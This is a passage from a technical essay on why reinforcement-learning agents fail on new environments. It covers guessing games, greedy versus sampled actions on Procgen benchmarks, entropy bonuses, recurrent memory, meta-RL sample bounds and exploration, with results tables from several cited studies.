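With a single guess, the expected number of wrong guesses is 1 − Σ p(y)π(y). Moving any probability from the top label to a less likely one increases this number, so the agent should always guess the top label, and memory doesn't help. The square-root rule, which was the best memoryless strategy in the long game, would be wrong 53% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the top label.

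A classifier therefore does not need to account for its uncertainty. It should output "T-shirt" whether that label's probability is 73% or 99%, so training it to give one confident answer per picture also teaches it the right behavior for new pictures. In the long game, where the agent can guess again, the best first guess is still the most probable label. DQN goes wrong only from the second guess on, and it never needs a second guess on the training pictures.

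Ghosh and colleagues treat classification as the case where the discount factor γ is 0, so that only the first guess counts, and derive the square-root rule for γ = 1. In the clothing example, the best memoryless agent guesses "T-shirt" every time when γ is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, later misses matter enough that it sometimes guesses "coat" too. Practical agents usually have discount factors close to 1, where spreading guesses across labels works better than repeating one.

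The escape also works only if all mistakes are equally bad, which they are not in the one-step switch game, and if there is no safer option, such as the zookeeper's peeking.

### Which tasks have this structure?

Repeating a guess is a bad strategy here because the episode continues after a miss and the agent can tell that it missed. Changing either condition can make DQN's behavior optimal. Suppose every episode lasts exactly 20 guesses, each wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and the agent never learns which were wrong. It then faces the same one-guess problem 20 times. Its best strategy is to say "T-shirt" every time, which averages 5.3 wrong guesses, compared with 10.7 for the square-root rule. If the agent learns the result of each guess, it can eliminate labels until it finds the right one and then repeat that, which brings the average back to 0.35 but requires memory. Randomness helps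 a memoryless agent in the original game only because one correct guess ends the episode.

How people use a system can decide which of these games it is playing. A language model should give its most likely answer if it gets one attempt at a question, but if it can retry until a checker accepts its answer, it needs to avoid repeating rejected answers.

Trying options in order of confidence is also optimal only if all wrong guesses cost the same. If they have different fixed costs, the swapping argument shows that the agent should try options in order of probability divided by cost, highest first. A door with a 30% chance of being the right one that costs 1 to try should come before a door with a 40% chance that costs 4. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes a task of this kind. An agent has to leave a room with four doors, only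 one of which is unlocked, and the label of a photograph indicates which. The agents learned from recorded data and were tested on new photographs. A fixed policy that misreads the photograph walks to a locked door and keeps trying to open it. Policies that changed their choice after a failed attempt escaped more often, and the most successful one tended to try nearby doors first instead of following its order of confidence. This agent had learned to adapt during training, whereas the recovery in the clothing experiment was programmed by hand.

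If the first error ends the episode, the agent has no second guess to improve. A robot that drives off a ledge gains nothing from remembering the fall, and occasional random steps near the edge make a fall more likely. The agent can only do better by choosing a different first action, which may mean taking a slower route that is safe in every environment the evidence allows. Many games contain both recoverable and fatal mistakes. An agent that walks into a wall may get the same screen back and repeat the move, as the DQN agent repeats its label. A random move can free the agent from the wall, but it can also be fatal near an enemy whose touch ends the game.

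## What do the failures look like on benchmark games?

Ghosh and colleagues designed the clothing task to expose an agent that repeats its mistakes. Ordinary video games weren't designed for this, but agents trained on a limited set of a game's levels often fail on new ones too, and some score lower than they would by pressing buttons at random.

### Memorized levels

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a simple version of *The Legend of Zelda*, where the player must collect a key and reach a door while enemies roam the maze. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which, like PPO, trains a network to output action probabilities. After 60 million steps on a single level, the agents averaged 6.97 out of 8 possible points on it. The researchers then tested them on four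 other hand-designed levels and two sets of generated levels. The average scores ranged from −0.58 to 0.51, and on four of these six tests they were lower than the score of uniformly random play. The shortfalls were all less than a point and come from only four trained agents, so they are weak evidence that training did harm. But the low scores on all six tests show that the agents had learned almost nothing they could use on another level.

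Agents trained on four hand-designed levels scored about 7 to 8 on those and 1.91 on the fifth. Training on an endless supply of generated levels worked better. At the highest difficulty, agents trained this way scored 3.56 on new levels from the same generator, but −0.62 on one of the hand-designed levels, where random play scored 0.18.

Cobbe and colleagues produced a similar failure in 2019 by giving agents Procgen levels in a fixed order. An agent advanced when it completed a level, and the episode ended when the agent failed, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found from the scores that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

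An agent can even memorize levels whose layout it cannot see. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid the walls and the goal from an agent in Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The agent saw only its own position, but it had a memory. It reached the cheese in 85% of its 128 training mazes but did only about as well as a random policy in new ones. The agent can identify a training maze by bumping into its walls, and then follow a memorized route.

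More recent work has found the same pattern outside games. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), PPO agents learned to break into simulated computer networks. Agents trained on four fixed networks averaged 195 points there but failed badly on 100 new ones. Scanning a given machine on a fixed network always returns the same answer, so an agent can memorize a sequence of moves. Agents trained on freshly generated networks averaged 167 points on both training and test networks. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO agents trained in one fixed version of a simulated physics task earned consistently low rewards in other versions, even after 30 million steps.

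### Two hundred training levels

The standard Procgen protocol trains on 200 levels, which makes memorization harder. Zisselman and colleagues list PPO's scores after 25 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The table gives eight of the 16 games. The last column is the lower constant that Cobbe and colleagues use to rescale scores. They obtained it by training an agent that receives no image.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | Agent without an image |
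|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 5 |
| FruitBot | 28.8 | 26.2 | −1.5 |

Finding the cheese in Maze earns 10 points, so the agents solved 91% of the training mazes and 56% of the new ones. An agent that can't see the maze solves about half, so seeing it helped very little on new levels. In Heist, the player must find colored keys in a maze and open locks to reach a gem. The agents did worse on new Heist levels than an agent that sees nothing, which Zisselman and colleagues call severe overfitting.

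FruitBot agents lost less than a tenth of their score. In that game a robot moves past walls and collects fruit, and steering toward nearby fruit is a good idea in any level. In a maze, though, the correct turn depends on that maze's layout. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this is why methods that teach an agent to ignore colors and backgrounds help in many Procgen games but have barely improved Maze and Heist.

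Training for longer didn't help. After 50 million steps, the Heist agents scored 8.0 on training levels, up from 6.1, but only 2.5 on new ones. The Maze agents scored 9.5 on training levels and 5.8 on new ones. Training on more levels does help, but Cobbe and colleagues found that at Procgen's hard setting, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap even after training on 20,000 mazes, in a harder game where the agent saw only the cells around it.

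Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 Maze levels. Its return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, which acts at random. Too little training can't explain the low score, since the agent would have done better with none. A mouse that wanders at random sometimes finds the cheese, and training presumably replaced the wandering with habits that worked in those 50 mazes but not in others.

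### The same agents with sampled and greedy actions

If commitment to a wrong choice causes such failures, an agent should do worse when it always takes its most probable action than when it samples. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) makes this comparison on eight Procgen games. Six PPO agents per game, three with each of two network designs, trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Keshari then froze the agents and tested each on 100 held-out levels, for 384 episodes with sampled actions and 384 with greedy ones. The random floor, which is the score from acting at random, comes from the same levels.

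| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. The agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but the same networks scored about half as much as random play when they chose actions greedily, in all six runs.

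A Heist level is worth either 10 points or 0, so average scores can be converted to success rates. Random play solved about 32% of the held-out levels, sampled actions 29% and greedy actions 5%. The difference between random play and sampled actions is within the margin of error.

Greedy play did better than sampled play in all six FruitBot runs and in five of six BossFight runs. A random move can hurt the player in both games, because FruitBot penalizes picking up anything that isn't fruit and BossFight requires dodging projectiles. In StarPilot, BigFish and Dodgeball, the results of greedy and sampled play were too close to tell apart. Because the difference varies by game, no fixed correction can convert sampled scores into greedy ones.

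These agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on held-out levels and only 0.25 on training levels, on a normalized scale where 0 is roughly the score of an agent without an image and 1 is close to the best possible. The PPO agents of Zisselman and colleagues, with about three times as much training, scored 7.4 in BossFight and 8.6 in CoinRun, compared with 1.36 and 5.72 here. Keshari also ran only 16 copies of the game in parallel, a quarter of the usual number. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO can stop improving because it collects too few samples between updates, and that running more copies can fix this. This may be why some of the agents were indecisive.

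Six runs per game are also too few to establish the smaller effects. In BigFish and BossFight, every run with sampled actions beat random play, but the runs varied so much that their average isn't significantly better than random after correcting for tests on eight games. The experiments used only PPO and covered only half of Procgen's games, leaving out Maze. These limits don't undermine the Miner comparison, which uses the same networks on the same levels, but a stronger agent's policy might be less random and lose less when played greedily.

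Keshari trained agents in three of the games for 25 million steps. In Heist, the return from sampled actions on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, and the agents solved 69% of those levels. On held-out levels they showed no advantage over random play, with a return of 3.00 compared with 3.15. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.73 to +0.44, so any real advantage is probably less than about four levels in a hundred. Greedy actions scored 0.92. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies instead of 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time, but Zisselman and colleagues found much the same contrast in Heist with their own agents.

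### Why would a trained agent do worse than chance?

Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can repeat a failing path forever, whereas random play would eventually reach the goal. An agent that samples its actions may only slightly prefer one action over another, but greedy selection makes it take the preferred action every time.

Suppose an agent in a corridor goes right with probability 52% and left with 48% on one square, and these numbers are reversed on the next square to the right. A greedy agent, which always takes the most likely action, moves back and forth between the two squares until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions has a 48% chance of leaving the pair at every step. Procgen's levels are deterministic, so a greedy agent without memory can stay in such a loop as long as nothing else on the screen moves.

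Ghosh and colleagues describe the same behavior in a constructed maze, where the agent returns to the start if it ends up in the wrong place. A deterministic agent without memory takes the same path on every attempt, like the agent that always opens the left door.

Loops are also a problem in automated planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) notes that planners often avoid them by adding noise to the choice of action. Its tests include a deterministic alternative, in which the program records the states it has visited and takes the best action that leads to a new one.

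Procgen's controls offer another explanation. All the games share the same 15 actions, but many of these are duplicates, so each game has only 4 to 11 actions that differ in effect. In Miner, three of the actions move the player left. If an agent gives each of them a probability of 20% and gives "up" 25%, its total probability of moving left is 60%, but greedy selection moves it up.

Keshari tested whether split probabilities were the main problem by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions, choosing the group with the highest total and then taking the most probable action in that group. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist. It did not significantly improve scores in any of the eight games, and scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner, from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. These results suggest that split probabilities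 were not the main problem.

That makes split probabilities a less likely cause, but it doesn't prove that loops are the cause. Keshari looked for equivalent actions by trying all 15 from the same game states and comparing what happened over five steps. The states came from random play, so actions that matched there may differ in states that only a trained agent reaches. This seems to have happened in StarPilot, where merging actions reduced the average from 17.89 to 14.70 even though sampled and greedy actions had done about equally well. Keshari didn't isolate the effect of looping either. Counting how often greedy agents return to an identical screen would test it directly, as would giving them the planners' rule against revisiting states.

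In Miner, greedy play failed even on the levels the agents had trained on. Greedy actions earned 1.21 there, compared with 7.48 for sampled actions and 1.24 for random play. The theory of epistemic uncertainty describes agents like the zookeeper and the clothing agent, which behaved perfectly in training and went wrong only on new maps and pictures. The Miner agents, however, had not mastered their training levels. PPO improves the policy that samples its actions, and training never tests whether the most probable actions would work on their own. The result shows that committing to the most probable action can hurt a half-trained agent, but most of the harm has nothing to do with the levels being new.

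Indecision alone doesn't explain the failure, because greedy selection ruined the score in Miner but raised it in FruitBot, even though average entropy was nearly the same in both. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0 if one action is certain and 2.71 if all 15 are equally likely. It averaged 2.09 in Miner and 2.08 in FruitBot, and equivalent actions accounted for 66% of it in each game. One difference is that FruitBot scrolls, so the robot soon faces a new screen whatever it does, while a Miner player can stay in the same place. This fits the looping explanation, but the games differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it.

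### What can a generalization gap show?

In Heist, the gap between training and held-out return after 8 million steps was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The greedy agent scored far below random play on both training levels (1.16) and held-out levels (0.45), so its smaller gap is not evidence that it generalized better. In CoinRun, the gap with sampled actions was just 0.02, but the scores were 5.74 and 5.72, compared with the 5 that an agent can get without image input.

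Part of a gap can also come from one set of levels being harder than the other. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39 without any learning. That difference may be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.24. If it is real, it accounts for about a quarter of the 1.54 gap. Measuring random play on both sets of levels takes only minutes, and a researcher can then subtract its scores from the agent's.

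The three games with longer runs show how little a change in the gap means on its own. The figures are for sampled actions.

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M → 25M steps | Gap, 8M → 25M steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |

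The gap between performance on training levels and new levels grew in all three games. On new levels, the agents with more training were about 50% better in StarPilot and somewhat worse in FruitBot, with no clear change in Heist. The gap doesn't show why an agent does worse on new levels. It might misread the image, for example, or commit too firmly to a plausible guess.

Even a correctly measured gap depends on which levels the test includes, and Procgen picks these at random unless the researcher fixes them. Keshari compared the two network designs by testing the long-trained Heist agents on three different draws of levels. The p-value for the difference in held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked statistically significant depended on the draw.

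Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how they choose actions at test time. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with methods like PPO. In nine, sampling is the program's default rather than an explicit setting in the evaluation code. Six of the eleven report a running average collected during training. They measure training and held-out scores the same way, so comparing the two is fair, but the average mixes several versions of the agent and doesn't describe any one finished agent. Keshari doesn't claim that any published score is wrong.

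The audit matters for the theory because the switch games and the clothing task show the dangers of a deterministic policy, while most published Procgen scores describe agents that still act partly at random. If PPO does badly on new levels while sampling its actions, greedy selection can't be the reason. The collapse on 50 mazes is probably an example, because Ghosh and colleagues built their agents on the code of Prioritized Level Replay, one of the audited projects, which samples at test time by default. If they kept that default, their PPO agent did worse than an untrained network even though it could try a different action at every step.

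## Can added randomness or memory repair a standard agent?

When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the best memoryless policy may have to choose some actions at random, and the best policy overall usually needs memory. Designers can easily add randomness or memory to a standard algorithm, but whether this helps the agent in new environments depends on where it acts at random and what it learns to remember.

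### Two kinds of added randomness

Epsilon-greedy noise, the simplest kind, makes the agent pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action it rates highest. DQN agents normally do this during training to try different actions. If the DQN agent in the clothing task kept the noise at test time, it would no longer repeat one wrong label every time but would recover slowly. With ten labels and ε = 0.1, it has only a 1% chance per guess of naming the right label for a picture it has misread. Over 20 guesses, its average number of misses on such a picture falls from 20 to 18.

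More noise helps with pictures the network misreads but causes more wrong guesses on pictures it reads correctly. In the earlier example, where the network's top label is right for 80% of test pictures, noise lowers the average number of wrong guesses per picture from 4 to 3.7 with ε = 0.1 and to 3.1 with ε = 0.5. No other value of ε does noticeably better than 0.5. Guessing at random only after a miss lowers the average to 1.8.

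Entropy regularization adds a bonus for varied actions during training. The algorithm maximizes the return plus β times the entropy of the action probabilities, where the weight β determines how much randomness is worth. In a one-step task where action k gives reward r_k, it chooses probabilities π_k to maximize

Σ π_k r_k − β Σ π_k ln π_k.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave this total unchanged, so r_k − β ln π_k is the same for every action. This makes π_k proportional to exp(r_k/β). Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. The agent acts almost uniformly at random when β is large and almost greedily when β is small.

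### A case where the entropy bonus is exactly right

In the repeated guessing game, the best memoryless agent names each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's posterior probability p_k. An entropy-regularized agent trained on a one-guess game can learn exactly this policy if the designer chooses the rewards so that exp(r_k/β) is proportional to √p_k, or equivalently

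p_k ∝ exp(2r_k/β).

Ghosh and colleagues prove this for β = 1, as a special case of the 2019 result by Eysenbach and Levine.

If the one-guess game gives rewards of 0.69 for "T-shirt", 0 for "coat" and −0.41 for "dress" (the natural logarithms of 2, 1 and 2/3), the entropy-regularized agent chooses the labels in the ratio 6:3:2. This matches the square-root rule for the picture that is a T-shirt with probability 36/49, a coat with probability 9/49 and a dress with probability 4/49. Eysenbach and Levine extended the result from a hidden correct action to a hidden goal state that takes several steps to reach, provided the rewards can change over time.

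To set these rewards, however, the designer must already know the posterior, because each reward is half the logarithm of a label's probability, plus a constant. Designers normally set rewards to describe the task. The formula can then be used in reverse to find the label probabilities for which the resulting policy is ideal. Suppose the one-guess game pays 0 for the right label and −1 for each of the nine wrong ones. With β = 1, the resulting policy is ideal for repeated guessing if the top label has a 45% chance of being right. With β = 0.5, it is ideal if that chance is 86%. For a given β, the required chance is the same for every picture, whether clear or ambiguous.

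### A goal at the far left or the far right

Ghosh and colleagues use a second game to prove that an agent can do badly if it is equally random everywhere. The agent starts at the top of a branching tree and goes left or right at each level. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or far right of the bottom row. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while reaching any other spot in that row sends the agent back to the top. The game resembles the two-door problem, except that the agent must make a series of correct moves to try a door.

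Suppose that one pass through the tree discounts the reward by a factor of 0.9, and that a policy reaches the goal with probability p on each pass. Its return x satisfies x = 0.9 × (p + (1 − p)x), so

x = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The best memoryless policy picks one of the two sides with equal probability at the top and then goes straight to the corner on that side, so p = 1/2. If it also makes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine lower levels, p falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19. The table also gives the returns for a tree with 50 levels and the same discount per pass.

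| Memoryless policy | Return with 10 levels | Return with 50 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random at the top, then straight to the corner | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The same, with 10% wrong turns at lower levels | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Always the same path to one corner | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random at every level | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An agent with memory could try one corner and then the other, for an average return of 0.86, so a single coin toss at the top gives an agent without memory nearly all the same benefit. Epsilon-greedy adds the same amount of randomness at every level, but the agent needs more at the top, where it doesn't know which way to go, and none below, where it does. Suppose an agent prefers left at the top, knows the way to the corner on either side, and makes the move it doesn't prefer 10% of the time at every level. Its average return in the 10-level tree is 0.51.

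The harm from randomness depends on how often the agent takes a wrong turn and how many correct moves it needs. With 1% wrong turns, its return in the 50-level tree is still 0.73. But if an agent keeps at least some fixed amount of randomness in every state, however small, then in a deep enough tree it performs almost as badly as uniform play, relative to the best memoryless policy. Removing all randomness also fails, because a fixed path can reach only one of the two corners.

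An agent trained with an entropy bonus can still be nearly deterministic wherever one action is worth much more than the others, so it could learn to go straight to a corner in the lower part of the tree. But it learns these values in the training environments. It ends up random where mistakes reduced reward only slightly in training, and those need not be the places where it lacks knowledge at test time. On new levels, its randomness depends on how the network extrapolates. The network might spread its probabilities more widely on unfamiliar screens, but the bonus doesn't train it to do so.

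### Randomness on benchmark games

Many of the agents that failed on new Procgen levels already had an entropy bonus. Zisselman and colleagues trained PPO with an entropy weight of 0.01, and Ghosh and colleagues also used entropy regularization for their PPO agents, including those that collapsed after training on 50 mazes. A standard bonus therefore isn't enough to prevent these failures, but these results don't show whether a stronger one would help.

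Added noise can still be useful. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which noise in the observations, the actions or the network itself improved generalization. They suggest this happens because noise makes the training task partially observed, so the agent has to learn behavior that works without complete information. That partial observability isn't necessarily the kind that limited training creates.

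Zisselman and colleagues made random actions depend on uncertainty. They trained an ensemble of ten agents on 200 Maze levels, and the ensemble took a random action whenever too few agents agreed. It scored 6.2 out of 10 on new mazes, compared with 5.6 for a single PPO agent, though some of that gain may come from combining the agents' votes. Random moves are also a slow way to search a maze, since they often undo each other. When a learned exploration policy replaced the random actions, the score rose to 8.2. An agent therefore needs something useful to do when it stops trusting its usual policy, as well as a way to know when to stop.

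### What training teaches an agent to remember

An agent with memory usually has a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it with every new observation. The hidden state can in principle store everything the agent has found out about its environment during the episode. But training strengthens only the uses of memory that increase the return in the training environments.

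In the clothing task, an agent with memory could end up not using it. Once the agent has learned all 10,000 training pictures, it names every label correctly at the first attempt, so it gains no reward from remembering failed guesses. It might learn to eliminate labels early in training, when it still makes mistakes, but once the mistakes stop, no reward maintains the habit. The same is true of any fully observed training task that an agent can master, because a memoryless policy is already optimal there.

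Results from Maze are consistent with this. Zisselman and colleagues added a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, to PPO and trained it on 200 levels. The score rose from 9.1 to 9.5 on training levels and fell from 5.6 to 5.4 on new ones. The fall is too small to show that memory did harm, but memory didn't repair the agent. It also lowered scores on new levels in Jumper and made little difference in Miner.

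Memory had a clear use in their hidden-wall maze, but the agent used it to recognize the 128 training mazes and follow memorized routes. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a wall to the left, are enough to tell those mazes apart, since 2⁷ = 128. Across ten training runs, the agent's test score never rose above the untrained network's.

The agent had a more general strategy available, which was to follow the wall on one side. Zisselman and colleagues programmed this well-known way to explore a maze as a benchmark for their exploring agents. But wall-following usually takes longer than a memorized route, so it earns a lower discounted return in training. Like the zookeeper, the agent learned the strategy that works best when it has complete knowledge of the training environments.

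This agent did use its memory to reduce its uncertainty within an episode, as the theory of POMDPs recommends, but for the wrong set of possible worlds. Its behavior suits a posterior that gives each of the 128 training mazes a probability of 1/128 and every other maze zero. In a new maze, bumping into a few walls can rule out all 128, and training has given the agent no guidance on what to do next.

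Changing the reward can make the same kind of memory useful. In the same study, agents rewarded for visiting new places explored mazes better with a GRU than without one, regardless of the number of training levels. Remembering where it has already been helps such an agent as much in a new maze as in a familiar one.

### How many training tasks does memory need?

In most studies of meta-reinforcement learning, agents trained on a practically endless supply of tasks, which hides the problem of memorization. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, asked what happens when the agent has only N training tasks, drawn at random from the same distribution as the test task. The agent can practice on these tasks without limit, and its policy can use the whole history of the episode.

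The simplest guarantee depends on the number of possible policies. A deterministic policy with memory has to specify an action for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps T. With 5 states, 2 actions and 2 possible costs, it grows roughly as 20^T, which is about 10 trillion for 10 steps. The number of training tasks needed for the guarantee grows at the same rate.

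Tamar and colleagues prove that some problems require exponentially many tasks. Their example has 2^T worlds, each with its own secret string of T binary digits. As the agent moves, the states it passes through very probably spell out the string. Only the last action affects the cost, and the right choice depends on the string. If the agent trains on 2^T randomly drawn tasks, as many as there are worlds, some worlds come up more than once and about 37% never come up. With T = 20, an agent trained on about a million tasks has no experience of over a third of the worlds. In those worlds, it can remember all 20 digits and still not know which last action to take.

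The result changes if the agent gets several attempts in the same test world. It can then choose a last action, see the result, and switch on the next attempt if the choice was wrong. This strategy fails at most once, however few tasks the agent trained on. The agent has memory in both cases, but here it learns from the results of its own actions, so it doesn't need to have seen the world before.

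Randomness can also limit memorization. Tamar and colleagues analyze a penalty that, like an entropy bonus, pushes the action probabilities toward uniform. With this penalty, removing one training task changes the best policy only slightly, so the policy can't depend much on any single task. They use this stability to bound how far the policy falls short of the Bayes-optimal one. The bound includes a term that grows with the penalty's weight, because forcing a policy to be random makes it do worse in training.

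Such guarantees can be very loose. With ten equally likely worlds, two actions, ten steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound for this penalty needs about 650,000 training tasks to rule out the worst possible performance with 90% confidence, even with the best choice of weight. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) gives a much better bound for a finite set of worlds by measuring how quickly the frequencies in the training sample approach the true ones. In this example, that bound needs only about a hundred tasks and no penalty. This is consistent with the example with secret strings, because the number of worlds there is exponential.

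### Why the number of dimensions matters

In many families, tasks vary continuously, so no agent could train on all of them. Rimon and colleagues treat each task as a point described by d numbers, such as a goal's coordinates or a robot's weight. They estimate how tasks are distributed by placing a small bell curve around each training task, then train the agent on new tasks drawn from that estimate. If the true distribution is smooth, the bound on the agent's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of training tasks. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks when d = 1 and about 4,000 times as many when d = 10. The bound grows only linearly with episode length.

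Rimon and colleagues tested this on a task with d = 1, in which the agent must find a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle. The best strategy is to search along the arc until it finds the goal, then go straight there from then on. The agent used VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement-learning method in which a recurrent network summarizes the episode so far and PPO trains the policy. Results were averaged over 15 training runs and tested on 50 new goals. With 10 training goals the agent failed on the new ones, and with 40 it was close to optimal. Training on extra, imagined goals improved results modestly when there were 20 or 30 real ones. With 10 the agent still failed, and with 40 the extra goals gave no further improvement because it was already close to optimal.

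The number of training tasks alone is a poor guide to whether an agent with memory will generalize. With forty goals on a half-circle, neighboring goals are on average less than five degrees apart, so a new goal is usually close to a familiar one. A maze layout depends on the positions of dozens of walls, so even with 128 training mazes, almost every new maze is very different from all of them. Moving a single wall can also change the correct route completely.

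### Memory and changed physics

In more recent experiments, memory did help when the physics of a simulated robot changed without the agent being told. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports tests on a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The agents learned from recordings in which each robot had 0.5 or 1.5 times its usual mass and damping (a resistance to motion). The tests used the usual values, which lie between the training settings, and twice the usual values, which lie outside that range.

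An agent with a GRU that covered the last 32 steps roughly matched or beat every other method in all six combinations of robot and setting. Its advantage was clearest at double mass and damping. At the usual mass and damping, the same method without memory already matched a reference agent on two of the three robots, so memory had little to repair. Giving the network the last four observations and actions as one larger input instead made results worse than having no memory in five of the six cases.

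These agents had only two training settings for each robot, far fewer than the 128 hidden-wall mazes. But mass and damping changed together, by a single factor, so d = 1. A robot's response to a push gives evidence of how heavy it is, and a somewhat heavier robot is likely to need a similar adjustment, whereas the route through a new maze may have nothing in common with the training routes. The recordings were also unusually varied, because an algorithm designed for exploration had collected them. According to the study, the method may struggle with narrower data.

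*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on imagined episodes. It adds a separate network, trained to summarize recent steps in a way that helps predict the next observation. The summary predicts better if it includes facts such as the strength of gravity. DreamerV3 already has a recurrent memory, so the experiment compares two kinds of memory rather than an agent with memory and one without.

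In one task the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in the tests, and the length of the string also varied. Within the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the best version with the added network scored 0.37 when the agent received exact measurements (88% better than DreamerV3 alone) and 0.27 when it received images (96% better). Even so, the agent lost well over half the score it got within the training range. In a walking task with milder changes, the added network improved the score by only 4%, to 0.78, when the agent received exact measurements.

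In the ball task, the added network did better than agents that received the true gravity and string length. With exact measurements, those agents scored 0.23 and 0.28. Röder and colleagues suggest that they overfitted to the training values. But in the walking task with images, an agent with the true values scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best version without them. The best version of the added network also differed between the two tasks, and a designer would have to choose one before knowing the test results.

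Besides the number of dimensions, these experiments differ from the hidden-wall maze in how the agent's memory was trained. The maze agent learned what to remember from reward alone, while both of the 2025 methods trained their memory to predict how the environment would behave. Training on prediction encourages an agent to notice how heavy a robot is even when that knowledge doesn't yet increase its return. Either difference could explain why memory helped in one case and not in the other. To separate them, researchers could train a recurrent agent on reward alone with two robot masses, or train an agent's memory to predict hidden maze walls and test whether the agent solves new mazes.

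## What goes wrong in situations the training data did not cover?

An agent can fail even in an environment it trained in if the test puts it in states it rarely visited. To earn the highest return in training, it only has to act well in the states along its own route. Once it has found a good route, it seldom sees other states.

The update rule of Q-learning, the method behind DQN, shows what happens to those other states. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it applies

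Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, this changes only the entry for the action it has just taken. The entry for an untried action keeps whatever arbitrary number it started with. A neural network fills such gaps by extrapolating from other states, which may be no more accurate. Neither kind of error lowers the training score while the agent stays on its route.

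### A new start in a familiar grid

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrated this in a five-by-five grid. The agent can move in four directions and loses 0.04 per move, except that the move that reaches the goal, in one corner, earns 2 and ends the episode. In training the agent always starts in a neighboring corner, four moves from the goal, so the best possible return is 1.88. In the test it starts in the diagonally opposite corner, eight moves away, which lowers the best possible return to 1.72. Episodes stop after 250 moves, so an agent that never finds the goal gets −10.

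The researchers compared two agents that used the same table and update rule but chose their training actions differently. One used epsilon-greedy exploration. The other took the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the strength of exploration. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes. Jiang and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each of ten exploration settings, and report the setting with the best average test return.

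Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. The agent guided by visit counts also reliably took the best route from the new start. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse there, and its results varied widely between runs.

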